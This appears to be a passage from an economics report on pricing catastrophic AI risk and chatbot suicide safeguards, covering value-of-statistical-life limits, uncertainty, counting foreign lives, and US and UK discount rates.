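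If the threshold were $1,000 a year, the price of a year of life would fall to about $550,000, close to the wage evidence, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. Keeping the original threshold but setting θ to 1 also gives a plausible price, about $500,000 a year, and the planner then accepts a 45% risk. The 0.28% limit therefore comes from the version that is the worst fit to the evidence on the value of life. The acceptable risk differs fivefold between the two versions that fit well, but in both the planner would allow the technology at risks that many AI researchers consider realistic.

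Better health would raise the limit further. In an earlier paper, which Jones summarises in the 2025 slides, a society offered 10% yearly growth would accept at most about a 2% risk of extinction if extra consumption loses value quickly. If AI also halved death rates, the society would accept a risk of up to 25%, because people who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose. Growiec and Prettner leave health gains out of their main results but agree that including them would favour building the technology. They add that AI might also create new dangers, such as engineered diseases.

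Their second calculation assumes AI is inevitable and estimates how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. It uses θ = 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the technology or give up almost everything to make it safe. For a 1% risk of immediate extinction together with a 1% risk that an initially safe system causes extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 12% of consumption every year, forever. At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the figure is 25%.

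For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, that is $14,000 every year forever, whereas a $10 million VSL implies a single payment of $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. The planner pays more because the calculation counts humanity's whole future, including the enormous wealth that AI is supposed to bring. With growth of 5% instead of 30%, the payment falls to about 15% of consumption. The 30% growth rate is extrapolated from the rate of improvement in computing hardware. Of the main inputs, only the 1.75% growth rate for a world without AI comes directly from economic records.

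Growiec and Prettner compare these sums with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". The spending figure is now six years old. More importantly, they calculate the value of complete safety, not of what any actual programme would deliver. A society could value complete safety at a quarter of its consumption and still be right to spend only 1%, if spending more made AI no safer. Their numbers therefore set an upper limit on a sensible budget.

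Small budgets can be justified under much weaker assumptions. If the United States spent $10 billion a year on AI safety, then at a VSL of $10 million each year's spending would have to prevent 1,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 330,000. That reduction is about 0.6% of the risk this decade if the risk is 0.05%, the superforecasters' estimate, and only about 0.006% of it if the risk is 5%.

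## Why a price for small risks may not fit extinction

The models of catastrophe spending apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to the deaths of billions. The VSL is estimated largely from the pay of workers, whose average yearly risk of dying on the job is a few in 100,000. Some of the critics' arguments against this use of the VSL imply that it overstates the value of preventing extinction, others imply that it understates it, and several also apply to deaths linked to chatbots.

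### What people would pay when the risk is large

The VSL is a slope: the rate at which people trade money for safety when the change in risk is tiny. In the standard model:

VSL = (satisfaction if alive − satisfaction if dead) ÷ expected satisfaction from one more dollar

Paying for safety makes a person poorer. Each remaining dollar then matters more to them, which raises the bottom of the fraction, and they would lose less by dying, which lowers the top. So each further equal cut in risk is worth less to them than the one before.

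In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, Hammitt (2020) derived a formula for how fast the rate falls. His example is someone with $60,000, a 1% chance of dying this year and a VSL of $10 million that rises in proportion to wealth. The last column and the bottom row of the table below extend his formula to payments for accepting extra risk and to a much larger risk.

| Change in the risk of death | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Payment per expected death avoided | Least the person would take to accept it |
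|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million | $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million | $260,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Just under $60,000 | $600,000 | $2.6 trillion |

Even the $48,600 is hard to believe. Hammitt points out that American households with about this income spend $54,000 a year, a third of it on housing. The true rate probably falls faster than his formula implies.

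For small risks, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk is almost the same as the amount they would accept to take it, so regulators can ignore the difference. For large risks the two amounts are very far apart, because people can't pay more than they have, while extra money is worth less to them the richer they get and little to them if they die. If the VSL rose three times as fast as wealth, which is at the high end of existing estimates, no sum would persuade this person to accept a risk above about 0.3%. The $2.6 trillion comes from applying the formula far beyond any income that economists have studied, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows why the payment needed for someone to accept a large risk may have no limit.

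The relevant amount depends on who creates the danger. For a tax-funded safety budget, it makes sense to ask what people would pay to reduce the danger. If a company wants to release a system that might kill everyone, there is a good case for asking what people would want in return for accepting the danger. At a 1% risk, the second amount is more than five times the first.

A high starting risk has the opposite effect, raising what people should pay to reduce it. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, illustrate this with Russian roulette. A player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although each removes one bullet, because someone who will probably die has little reason to save money. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect. In Hammitt's model, it could nearly double the VSL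 of someone with a 50% chance of dying, but it adds only about 1% when the risk is 1%.

The best defence of using the value of a statistical life (VSL) is that real programmes change risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley's package would cut each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, and Hammitt's formula values that cut at about $9.6 million per expected death avoided, less than 5% below the full VSL. The objection is much stronger when the VSL is used to value removing a 1% or 10% risk, though Jones's full model allows for part of it by making each dollar matter more as people give up consumption.

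A whole country also has a budget. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that official VSLs put the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, while the country's entire output over the next 40 years is worth roughly $800 trillion today. Multiplying the VSL by the population therefore overstates what Americans could pay to avoid certain extinction. At the same rate, removing a 0.1% risk would cost about $3 trillion, which they could afford.

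Researchers could also directly measure what people would pay for larger risk reductions. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking people about cuts in risk of several percentage points, which are easier to understand, and then correcting the answers for income and starting risk. They have tested the correction only on simulated answers.

This problem largely does not apply to chatbot safeguards. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 a year, so even eliminating an average person's suicide risk would be a change of the size that wage studies cover. Users in acute crisis are the exception, because their risk may be very high. Their willingness to pay is also a poor guide for other reasons.

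### Whether tiny probabilities deserve a lower price

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that the usual VSL is too high for very unlikely disasters. He was assessing a particle collider on Long Island that a few people feared could destroy the Earth. Wage studies at the time implied about $5 million per life, but Posner used $50,000. He thought that willingness to pay shrinks faster than the probability of death, until people would ask almost nothing to bear a minuscule risk. Multiplying by 6 billion people and doubling the result to allow for future lives gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years:

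net benefit = $2.1 billion of research benefits − $1.7 billion of costs − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson replies that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. He gives the example of a peach that may carry lethal bacteria. The peach is either contaminated or not, the odds only describe the eater's ignorance, and anyone it kills is equally dead whatever the odds were. Johnson accepts that people may ask for disproportionately little compensation for bearing small risks, but he calls this irrational and thinks cost-benefit analysis should protect decisions from such mistakes.

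An example supports him. Suppose a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is made up of 1,000 separate risks of 1 in 100 million each. At $5 million per life, avoiding the whole risk is worth $50 to each person. If a regulator assesses the small risks one at a time and uses $50,000 per life, avoiding each one is worth a twentieth of a cent, and avoiding all of them is worth 50 cents. People face the same danger either way, but a company could make its product look a hundred times safer by splitting it into small projects.

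Posner's idea has some psychological support, since people often ignore dangers that seem very rare, but they can also give tiny risks great weight. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks*, analyse experiments in which people imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one pill from a pile of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. In 1998 about half refused. At a VSL of $10 million, that risk is worth one cent. Some participants said they would refuse however large the pile was, which no standard model of risk can explain. The pills and the money were imaginary, and some people may simply have disliked the idea of gambling with their lives. Still, if answers about tiny risks imply anything from almost nothing to $220 trillion per life, a single VSL taken from better-understood risks is a safer choice.

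Using $5 million per life turns Posner's narrow loss into a huge one. Johnson puts the cost of extinction at $30 quadrillion before counting future people, so a 1-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $30 billion, 75 times the collider's net benefit of $400 million. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is not very informative here, because changing Posner's guesses slightly, to $35,000 per life and somewhat larger research benefits, turns the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. That goes too far, because Posner's low value of life makes his result fragile by putting the project close to break-even. At $5 million per life, the collider's expected cost exceeds its net benefit unless the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 75 million.

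Even a tiny chance of extinction can mean many expected deaths. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised physicists who had reassured the public with an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance of disaster over the collider's ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that limit corresponds to up to 120 expected deaths. A more cautious calculation by another group allowed up to 60,000. These were upper limits, not estimates, and the physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think that no disaster was possible. Kent's comparison with radiation safety rules implied that the yearly risk should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵.

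Posner's discount would reduce the value placed on preventing chatbot deaths at least as much as it would for deaths in a catastrophe. If chatbots caused 100 suicides a year among 900 million users, the average user's annual risk would be 1 in 9 million. At $50,000 per life, the hypothetical $100 million safeguard would have to prevent 2,000 deaths a year to justify its cost, which is more than the number of suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021.

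### Deaths that come together

Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to value a shared danger differently from a private one. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), everyone faces a constant risk M of human extinction in each period, and a risk m of dying individually if humanity survives:

chance of dying in a given period = M + m − M × m

Selfish people in this model care only about their total risk of death, so an equal cut in either risk is worth almost exactly the same to them. On that view, a VSL estimated from accidents at work also applies to extinction. Surveys that found little extra concern about many deaths in one accident are consistent with this view.

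How much a government should pay to avoid one large catastrophe also depends on the other catastrophes it faces. Martin and Pindyck study two threats, pandemics that kill people and economic collapses that make everyone poorer. They convert each death into an equivalent loss of consumption. In their main version, if the VSL is seven times a person's lifetime consumption, one death reduces welfare by as much as a 73% fall in one person's consumption. They then calculate the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove each threat.

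| Threat removed | Lower-risk version | Higher-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Major pandemics | About 10% of consumption | 18% |
| Economic collapses | About 23% | 31% |

In the lower-risk version, a pandemic arrives on average every 50 years and kills about 4% of the population. Society would pay 10% to avoid pandemics, and about 40% of that amount comes from the threat of economic collapse. People who expect to be poorer feel any further loss more, so each danger makes it more valuable to remove the other. Removing both is therefore worth less than the sum of their separate values, because removing one makes removing the other less valuable.

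The budget also limits what society can pay to remove several dangers. If separate studies found that society would pay 30% of its consumption to remove each of three dangers, the three figures would add up to 90%, but paying 30% of what remained each time would come to 66%. A government that approved AI, pandemic and nuclear programmes on the strength of three such studies could easily commit too much, even if each study was correct. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP is open to this criticism, because his model contains no other catastrophe.

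Martin and Pindyck concede that a VSL based on small risks overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. Even if their VSL is cut by more than half, society would still be willing to pay 4–9% of consumption to avoid pandemics, which was $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. These figures are the most people would pay, and the measures could cost much less. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of US output, so valuing it separately from other dangers causes only a small error.

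Chatbot safeguards cost far too little for this problem to matter. Extinction risk affects their value only because extinction would also kill the people they had saved. If the risk were 1% a decade, a 16-year-old with 60 years left would lose about 1.8 of those years on average, which would lower the value of preventing that teenager's suicide by about 3%, before discounting.

### Unknown probabilities and extreme outcomes

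The arguments so far have assumed that somebody knows the probabilities. When nobody can specify them, economists call it "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, put extinction risk in this category in a May 2026 lecture (Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction*).

The best-known economic argument about such risks is the "dismal theorem", which Martin Weitzman published in a 2009 paper on climate change. It concerns how much people today should give up to make the future slightly richer. The answer is an average over all possible futures, with the most weight on the worst ones because extra money is worth most there. The result depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their severity rises.

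Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much each time consumption falls tenfold. If each tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each adds a tenth as much as the last to the dollar's average value, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, each adds 20 times as much as the last, and the total has no limit. Statisticians call the second distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that limited evidence about a catastrophe tends to produce fat tails, so the willingness to pay to avoid it could be infinite.

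William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that this holds only under special conditions, including that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. In 2011 Pindyck showed that limiting the value of an extra dollar makes willingness to pay finite even with a fat tail. Weitzman had recognised the need for a limit, and set one using a number he compared to a VSL for civilisation as a whole. A VSL also sets such a limit in Martin and Pindyck's model, where a death is equivalent to a large but finite loss of consumption.

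There is also a practical reason to reject infinite values. Johnson shows that if extinction is an infinite loss, a zero chance of it has an expected loss of zero, while a 1-in-a-trillion chance has an infinite expected loss. Describing the same "insignificant" risk as zero or as 1 in a trillion then leads to opposite verdicts on the collider. For AI, an infinite loss would rule out both building a system that might cause extinction and refusing to build one that might prevent it. The theorem is a good warning against ignoring the worst outcomes, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

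Leigh doesn't rely on the theorem and wants to keep cost-benefit analysis, which he thinks imposes discipline. He treats extinction as a separate economic category because it ends consumption permanently, whereas economies recover from wars and recessions. The lost consumption includes that of people not yet born, whom the next section considers. He also argues that official estimates may understate the risk, and that uncertainty is a reason to spend more because nobody can learn from an extinction. Estimates can also be too high, but a government that spends too much on safety research can cut the budget later, whereas it can't undo an extinction.

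A precautionary approach allows action against a risk whose probability is unknown. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against all risk forbids both. But he made an exception, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these he favoured a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest means available.

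Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They would also make developers show that a system is safe before selling it. That part of the argument is weaker, because in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel described the principle's legal status as still unsettled, and in a 2010 case the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as shifting the burden of proof.

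Druzin and colleagues' main opponent is the law professor John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. According to the summary of *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), regulators could not tell which research is dangerous, national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and nobody could verify an international ban. McGinnis also contrasts AI's benefits, which he considers certain, with a danger that experts disagree about, and he would wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio wording requires only that measures be cost-effective, which is a different test from weighing their costs against their benefits. According to a Lawfare article, governments have long regulated other risks without knowing their exact probabilities.

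Precaution alone can't determine whether to spend $10 billion or $10 trillion, because finding the cheapest way to reach a level of safety doesn't show how much safety to buy. Disagreement among experts is no reason to treat the probability as zero. McGinnis described the danger as neither imminent nor probable in 2022, but in 2026 the median expert estimated a 1% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. His practical objections to bans are stronger, but they don't apply to spending. He favours subsidies for AI that poses no existential threat, partly because they would build knowledge of the dangers, and Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety research and governance could also build that knowledge.

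The dismal theorem does not apply to chatbot suicides, because their number is limited and companies can correct a bad safeguard. The legal principle might apply, at least until companies have tested their safeguards in trials, because courts have extended it to health and a death is irreversible.

### Whose lives count

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, which is the usual practice in the United States. The 2003 White House guidance, quoted in David Dana's *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2011), told agencies to "focus on benefits and costs that accrue to citizens of the United States". A 2023 revision gave agencies more room to count effects abroad, but the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025.

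Counting foreign lives changes the result far more than most disputes about the VSL do. The table applies three rules for counting them to the same 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk. All three rows assume 8 billion people alive, a VSL of $7 million for Americans, and Shulman and Thornley's discounting. The middle row counts a foreign life as one-sixth of an American one, an invented fraction meant to reflect lower incomes.

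| Whose lives count | Expected deaths counted | Value before discounting | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 181,500 | $1.27 trillion | 1.6 |
| Everyone, with foreign lives at a sixth | 4.4 million | $6.2 trillion | About 8 |
| Everyone equally | 4.4 million | $31 trillion | About 40 |

The middle rule is based on willingness to pay, which depends on income, and many people would find it offensive. The bottom rule treats everyone alike, but its $31 trillion is more than people in poor countries could or would pay, so it does not describe anybody's preferences.

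Dana proposes a middle option, counting what Americans would pay to protect people abroad. The usual method treats that amount as zero. In his internet surveys, respondents read about climate change threats to lives and places in the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia or Latin America, and their answers strongly suggested that they don't value foreign lives at zero. Only 66 to 85 people answered each version, so the surveys can't supply a reliable figure. Adding what Americans would pay to what foreigners would pay to protect themselves could also count some of the benefit twice.

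In a country as large as the United States, the package's benefits exceed its cost even if only the country's own citizens are counted. This is not true of smaller countries. Australia has about 27 million people, so the same cut in risk would save about 15,000 Australian lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that benefit is worth $104 billion, about a quarter of the package's cost. If every government counted only its own citizens, most would refuse to pay for the package, although its worldwide benefits far exceed its cost. Chevalier raised the same problem about asteroid defence.

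Whose lives a regulator counts matters for chatbots too. Mathias Habib, whose family is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, lived in Lebanon. Even if all 115 million American adults who use AI tools used ChatGPT every week, they would make up only about one in eight of its 900 million weekly users. An American regulator who counts only deaths at home would ignore most of the people a worldwide safeguard protects.

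## Discount rates and future generations

Discounting gives people less weight the later a programme would save them, much as an American regulator who ignores deaths abroad gives people no weight because of where they live. The table shows what saving one life, valued at $10 million, is worth today.

| Discount rate | Saved in 10 years | Saved in 30 years | Saved in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
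| 7% | $5.1 million | $1.3 million | $12,000 |
| 3% | $7.4 million | $4.1 million | $520,000 |
| 2% | $8.2 million | $5.5 million | $1.4 million |

At an annual discount rate of 7%, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing about 870 deaths a century from now, and at 2% it is worth as much as preventing about seven.

Discounting has little effect on the estimated value of a chatbot safeguard that works this year, because its costs and benefits arrive almost together. Even at 7% a year, a six-month gap between them lowers the present value of the benefits by only about 3%. The discount rate matters more if an analyst values each remaining year of a teenager's life, because the rate then affects the value of a life year.

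The catastrophe programme is more sensitive to the discount rate. Shulman and Thornley put all its costs first and all its benefits last, so its benefit-cost ratio rises from 1.6 at 7% to 2.4 at 3% and 2.6 at 2%. If the spending and the protection were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would reduce them equally and the ratio would be about 3.2 at any discount rate.

### The Ramsey formula

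Many economists derive the discount rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the reasoning behind it in 1928:

r = δ + μg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The remaining term, δ, is "pure time preference", a reduction applied to future wellbeing only because it comes later.

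After t years of growth, people consume (1 + g)ᵗ times as much as now, so an extra pound is then worth 1 ÷ (1 + g)^(μt) of what it is worth today. Reducing this by a further δ a year gives a total discount of almost exactly δ + μg a year.

Until October 2026 the UK Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5%, based on 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ, 2% for g and an added 1% for catastrophic risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended changing every part except δ.

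| Part of the rate | Kind of question | Old UK value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | Mostly ethical | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (μ) | Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | Empirical | 2% | 1.5% |
| Catastrophes | Empirical, with few data | Adds 1% | Subtracts 0.5% |

Growth is the easiest part of the discount rate to settle with evidence. The old figure of 2% was the average British growth rate from 1949 to 1999, but growth over the last 50 years has been closer to 1.5%.

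Evidence is much less useful for choosing δ. A 2022 review cited in *The Paradox of Doom* found that adults in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a $10 million life saved in 30 years is worth about $1,900 today. The experiments show that people are impatient about their own rewards, but they don't show that a government should care less about someone because they were born later. Some economists therefore set δ at zero.

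The value of μ depends partly on how much people enjoy extra money and partly on a judgement about fairness. If future people will be richer, a high μ means today's poorer generation should give up less for them. The Treasury uses a similar number to give poor households more weight than rich ones today, and Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both discounting and this weighting.

The two catastrophe terms have opposite signs. The old one lowered the value of future benefits because a disaster might stop them from arriving, while the new one raises it because a disaster might leave people much poorer, making money saved for them especially valuable.

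Governments can also take a rate from financial markets, since public money could have earned a return elsewhere. Freeman and Groom recommended a risk-free rate of 2%, because their formula gives 1.875% and inflation-protected British government bonds were paying about 2%.

### Two changes of rate in the United States

*Circular A-4*, the 2003 White House guidance on regulatory analysis, told agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates what savers earn on government bonds after inflation, while the 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, which a costly regulation might displace.

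In April 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under President Biden proposed a single main discount rate of 1.7% and asked nine outside experts to review the draft. Blomquist (2025), one of the reviewers, later summarised the reviews in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. He found broad agreement that 1.7% was too low and falsely precise, and that agencies should test other rates. He also saw a near consensus on a main rate of about 3%.

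The comments he quotes are more divided than that. Joseph Cordes, Scott Farrow and William Pizer favoured 3%, and Blomquist himself wanted at least 3.4%. Kenneth Gillingham and Viscusi suggested 2%, although Viscusi wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well. Christina Romer preferred a rate between 2% and 3%. Joseph Aldy thought lowering the rate was reasonable but objected to using a single rate.

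The reviewers' strongest argument against 1.7% was that central banks had held interest rates down for years, so recent bond yields might be a poor guide to the future. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi noted that 3% matched the average yield on ten-year government bonds over the 30 years up to 2014. He also warned that courts could overturn a regulation if the agency had no good economic reason for its discount rate, and that citing OMB's guidance would not be enough.

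OMB settled on a 2% discount rate in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal on 31 January 2025, and OMB restored the 2003 version of the circular in February. Agencies have since returned to the old rates, which HHS used for its 2026 values for a year of life.

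Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would have revoked the 2023 guidance, because most of its changes made it easier for regulations to pass a cost-benefit test. He suggested reporting results at several discount rates, so that administrations with different views could use the same analysis. This would suit catastrophe spending well, since a programme that passes at 2%, 3% and 7% can be justified whichever of those rates an administration prefers.

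Gillingham supported another way to handle displaced investment, the shadow price of capital. Analysts raise a programme's cost to reflect the investment it displaces, then discount everything at the lower rate. If each dollar spent on the catastrophe programme cost society $1.20 in lost consumption (an invented figure), the programme's cost would rise from $400 billion to $480 billion, and the ratio at 2% would be about 2.2. This method is more accurate than applying 7% to everything, because displaced investment makes the programme more expensive but doesn't make the lives it saves less valuable.

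### Britain's new rate

The UK Treasury cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget of 28 October 2026. The same day, it updated *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2013), its manual for assessing public spending. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. Its announcement mentions other changes to discounting but doesn't list them.

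In Freeman and Groom's version, the 3% combines the 2% risk-free rate with 1% for the risk that comes from benefits rising and falling with the economy. A new road, for instance, is worth less in a recession because fewer people drive to work. Freeman and Groom recommend only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which are most valuable when society is in serious trouble. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified for the lower rate.

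Measures against an AI disaster seem to fit this description. At 1.5%, Shulman and Thornley's ratio would be about 2.7. An agency would keep discounting a chatbot safeguard at 3%, because its benefits depend little on the state of the economy. The agency could use both rates and still put the same price on every life, because the lower rate reflects when the help arrives and how badly people need it. But this reasoning applies best to a disaster that leaves survivors poorer, since after an extinction there would be nobody for whom money was unusually valuable.

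Freeman and Groom also recommend that the rate fall over time, to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75. One reason economists give for declining rates is uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At 1%, £1 in 100 years is worth 37p today, and at 5% it is worth less than 1p. The average is about 19p, which is equivalent to discounting at 1.7%. Over ten years, the same method gives 2.8%. The rate falls over longer periods because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. Under the recommended schedule, saving a life in 100 years, valued at £10 million, is worth about £780,000 today, compared with £520,000 at a constant 3%. On the social insurance schedule it is worth £3.4 million.

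Freeman and Groom think the Treasury should choose one measure of social welfare, rather than have analysts test several rates as the American reviewers want. They also want the Treasury to publish undiscounted yearly benefits alongside it, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. Using one measure makes it harder for a department to pick a convenient rate, but it also hides how much the result depends on ethical judgements such as δ.

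### Discounting lives

People can save or borrow money, but not years of health. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, health economist Hayden Holmes points out that many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health in old age. They have the opposite preference about money, which they would rather have sooner.

The growth term in the Ramsey formula, μg, also fits lives badly. An extra pound will mean less to richer people in 2056, but it would be strange to think that survival will. For this reason the Treasury's earlier guidance discounted health at 1.5% a year, leaving out μg and keeping 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophic risk.

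There is a good argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed in 1983 that using a lower rate for lives can justify endless delay. If saving a life costs $10 million and money earns 3% a year after inflation, an agency that invests the $10 million for ten years can save 1.34 lives instead of one. If it doesn't discount lives, waiting always looks better, even after the ten years are up.

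The argument assumes that the cost of saving a life stays the same and that the opportunity to save it will remain. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A company that delays a chatbot safeguard for ten years can't save the people who die in the meantime, and a government that sets money aside to prevent a catastrophe later might face the catastrophe first.

A rising VSL resolves much of the dispute. As people get richer, they will pay more for safety, so a death prevented in 30 years should have a higher money value than one prevented today:

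effective discount rate on lives ≈ r − η × g

Here η is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The US Department of Transportation sets η at 1, according to Viscusi. If η equals μ, the growth term cancels, leaving only pure time preference and any adjustment for risk.

HHS assumes that the VSL grows 1.1% a year, so a life valued at $10 million today would be valued at $13.9 million in 30 years. With that growth, the present value of a life saved in 30 years rises from $4.1 million to $5.7 million at a 3% discount rate, and from $1.3 million to $1.8 million at 7%. Shulman and Thornley hold the VSL constant over their ten-year wait. Growth of 1.1% a year would raise their ratio from 1.6 to 1.8.

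Freeman and Groom want British officials to convert each year's health gains into money, let the value of health rise over time, and discount at the ordinary rate. With health values rising by about 2% a year, discounting at the old ordinary rate of 3.5% is equivalent to discounting health gains at 1.5%, the same as the separate health rate. At the new ordinary rate of 3%, the equivalent is about 1%. Analysts would have to avoid raising the value of health while also using the separate health rate, because that would count income growth twice.

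### Discounting every year of life

At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley value the programme at $412 billion. They discount the ten-year wait but not the years of life that follow, so a year that someone would live in 2075 counts as much as one in 2036. Health economists normally discount the later years too, and they apply thresholds such as $100,000 to discounted QALYs.

Americans have 14.6 billion years of life left, or about 44 each. Discounted at 3% a year, 44 years are equivalent to about 24.3, and at 7% to about 13.6. At the 3% rate, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophic risk saves about 8.1 million discounted life-years.

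| Discount rate | Benefit with only the ten-year wait discounted | Benefit with the life years discounted too | Price per QALY needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $412 billion | $126 billion | $316,000 |
| 3% | $603 billion | $330 billion | $121,000 |
| 2% | $665 billion | $440 billion | $91,000 |

With consistent discounting, the $400 billion programme fails at both rates in the 2003 guidance and passes at the 2% rate in the 2023 guidance. The figures are approximate because they assume the average 44 years for everybody, which slightly overstates the benefit. Shulman and Thornley also count each year as one of full health. Adjusting for ordinary ill health, as HHS does, would cut the benefit by about a sixth, to $280 billion at 3% and about $370 billion at 2%, so the programme would fail at all three rates.

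This weakens their case less than it seems to. Shulman and Thornley argue that updating the old $50,000 threshold for inflation and income growth since 1995 would give more than $100,000, and the programme needs only $121,000 to break even at 3%, or about $143,000 after adjusting for health. At HHS's $726,000 per QALY, which already assumes a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $2 trillion after the same adjustment. Their main result avoids this problem because it uses the VSL, which puts a single price on a person's whole remaining life and already reflects how people discount their own later years. The programme therefore passes easily at the prices regulators use, but whether it passes at the prices health systems use depends on the discount rate.

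### Extinction risk in the discount rate

If humanity might not exist in 50 years, benefits due in 50 years should count for less. Growiec and Prettner build this into the discount rate in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model, a selfish person treats the risk of dying, m, and the risk of human extinction, M, alike. Somebody who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves does not, because new births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If the population size is constant, individual mortality drops out of the discount rate, which then equals M.

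Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become more worried about extinction will also become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They think this could help explain why governments spend so little on climate change, pandemics and AI risk. The one exception they allow is that people who believe a particular measure will lower this risk can support it while becoming less worried.

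That exception covers most of the spending at issue, since an AI safety programme aims to lower the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that society discounts at 2% for other reasons. A constant yearly income that lasts until extinction is then worth about 48 years of income today if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and 33 years if it is 1%. Although the higher risk makes the future worth less, it makes a safety programme that permanently removes a tenth of the risk about five times as valuable. The programme adds about 1.1 years of income at the higher risk and only 0.2 at the lower.

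The paradox applies more strongly to investments that do nothing about extinction, such as a railway, and to safety work that would take decades to pay off. The effect is small at the risks Shulman and Thornley assume. Their 1.85% chance of global catastrophe in a decade would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly discount rate even if every such catastrophe meant extinction, and would lower the value of a benefit ten years away by less than 2%. This seems unlikely to explain much of the neglect. The British Treasury's old figure of 1% a year would imply a 63% chance of an extinction-scale disaster within a century if it covered only such disasters, but the Treasury also meant it to cover events that make a project useless, such as wars and new technology.

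### The longtermist argument

About 80% of the years of life saved in Shulman and Thornley's case would go to Americans alive today, so leaving out children born before the catastrophe only lowers the benefit-cost ratio from 1.6 to about 1.3. The case therefore doesn't rely on distant generations, although some philosophers consider them the main reason to prevent extinction.

Longtermists are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future turns out. In the best-known version of their argument, an enormous number of people could live in the future, their lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better than one with fewer. Extinction would then be terrible mostly because it would prevent those lives. If 10 trillion people could live in the future (an invented figure), lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10,000 expected lives.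 At $10 million each, that is worth $100 billion.

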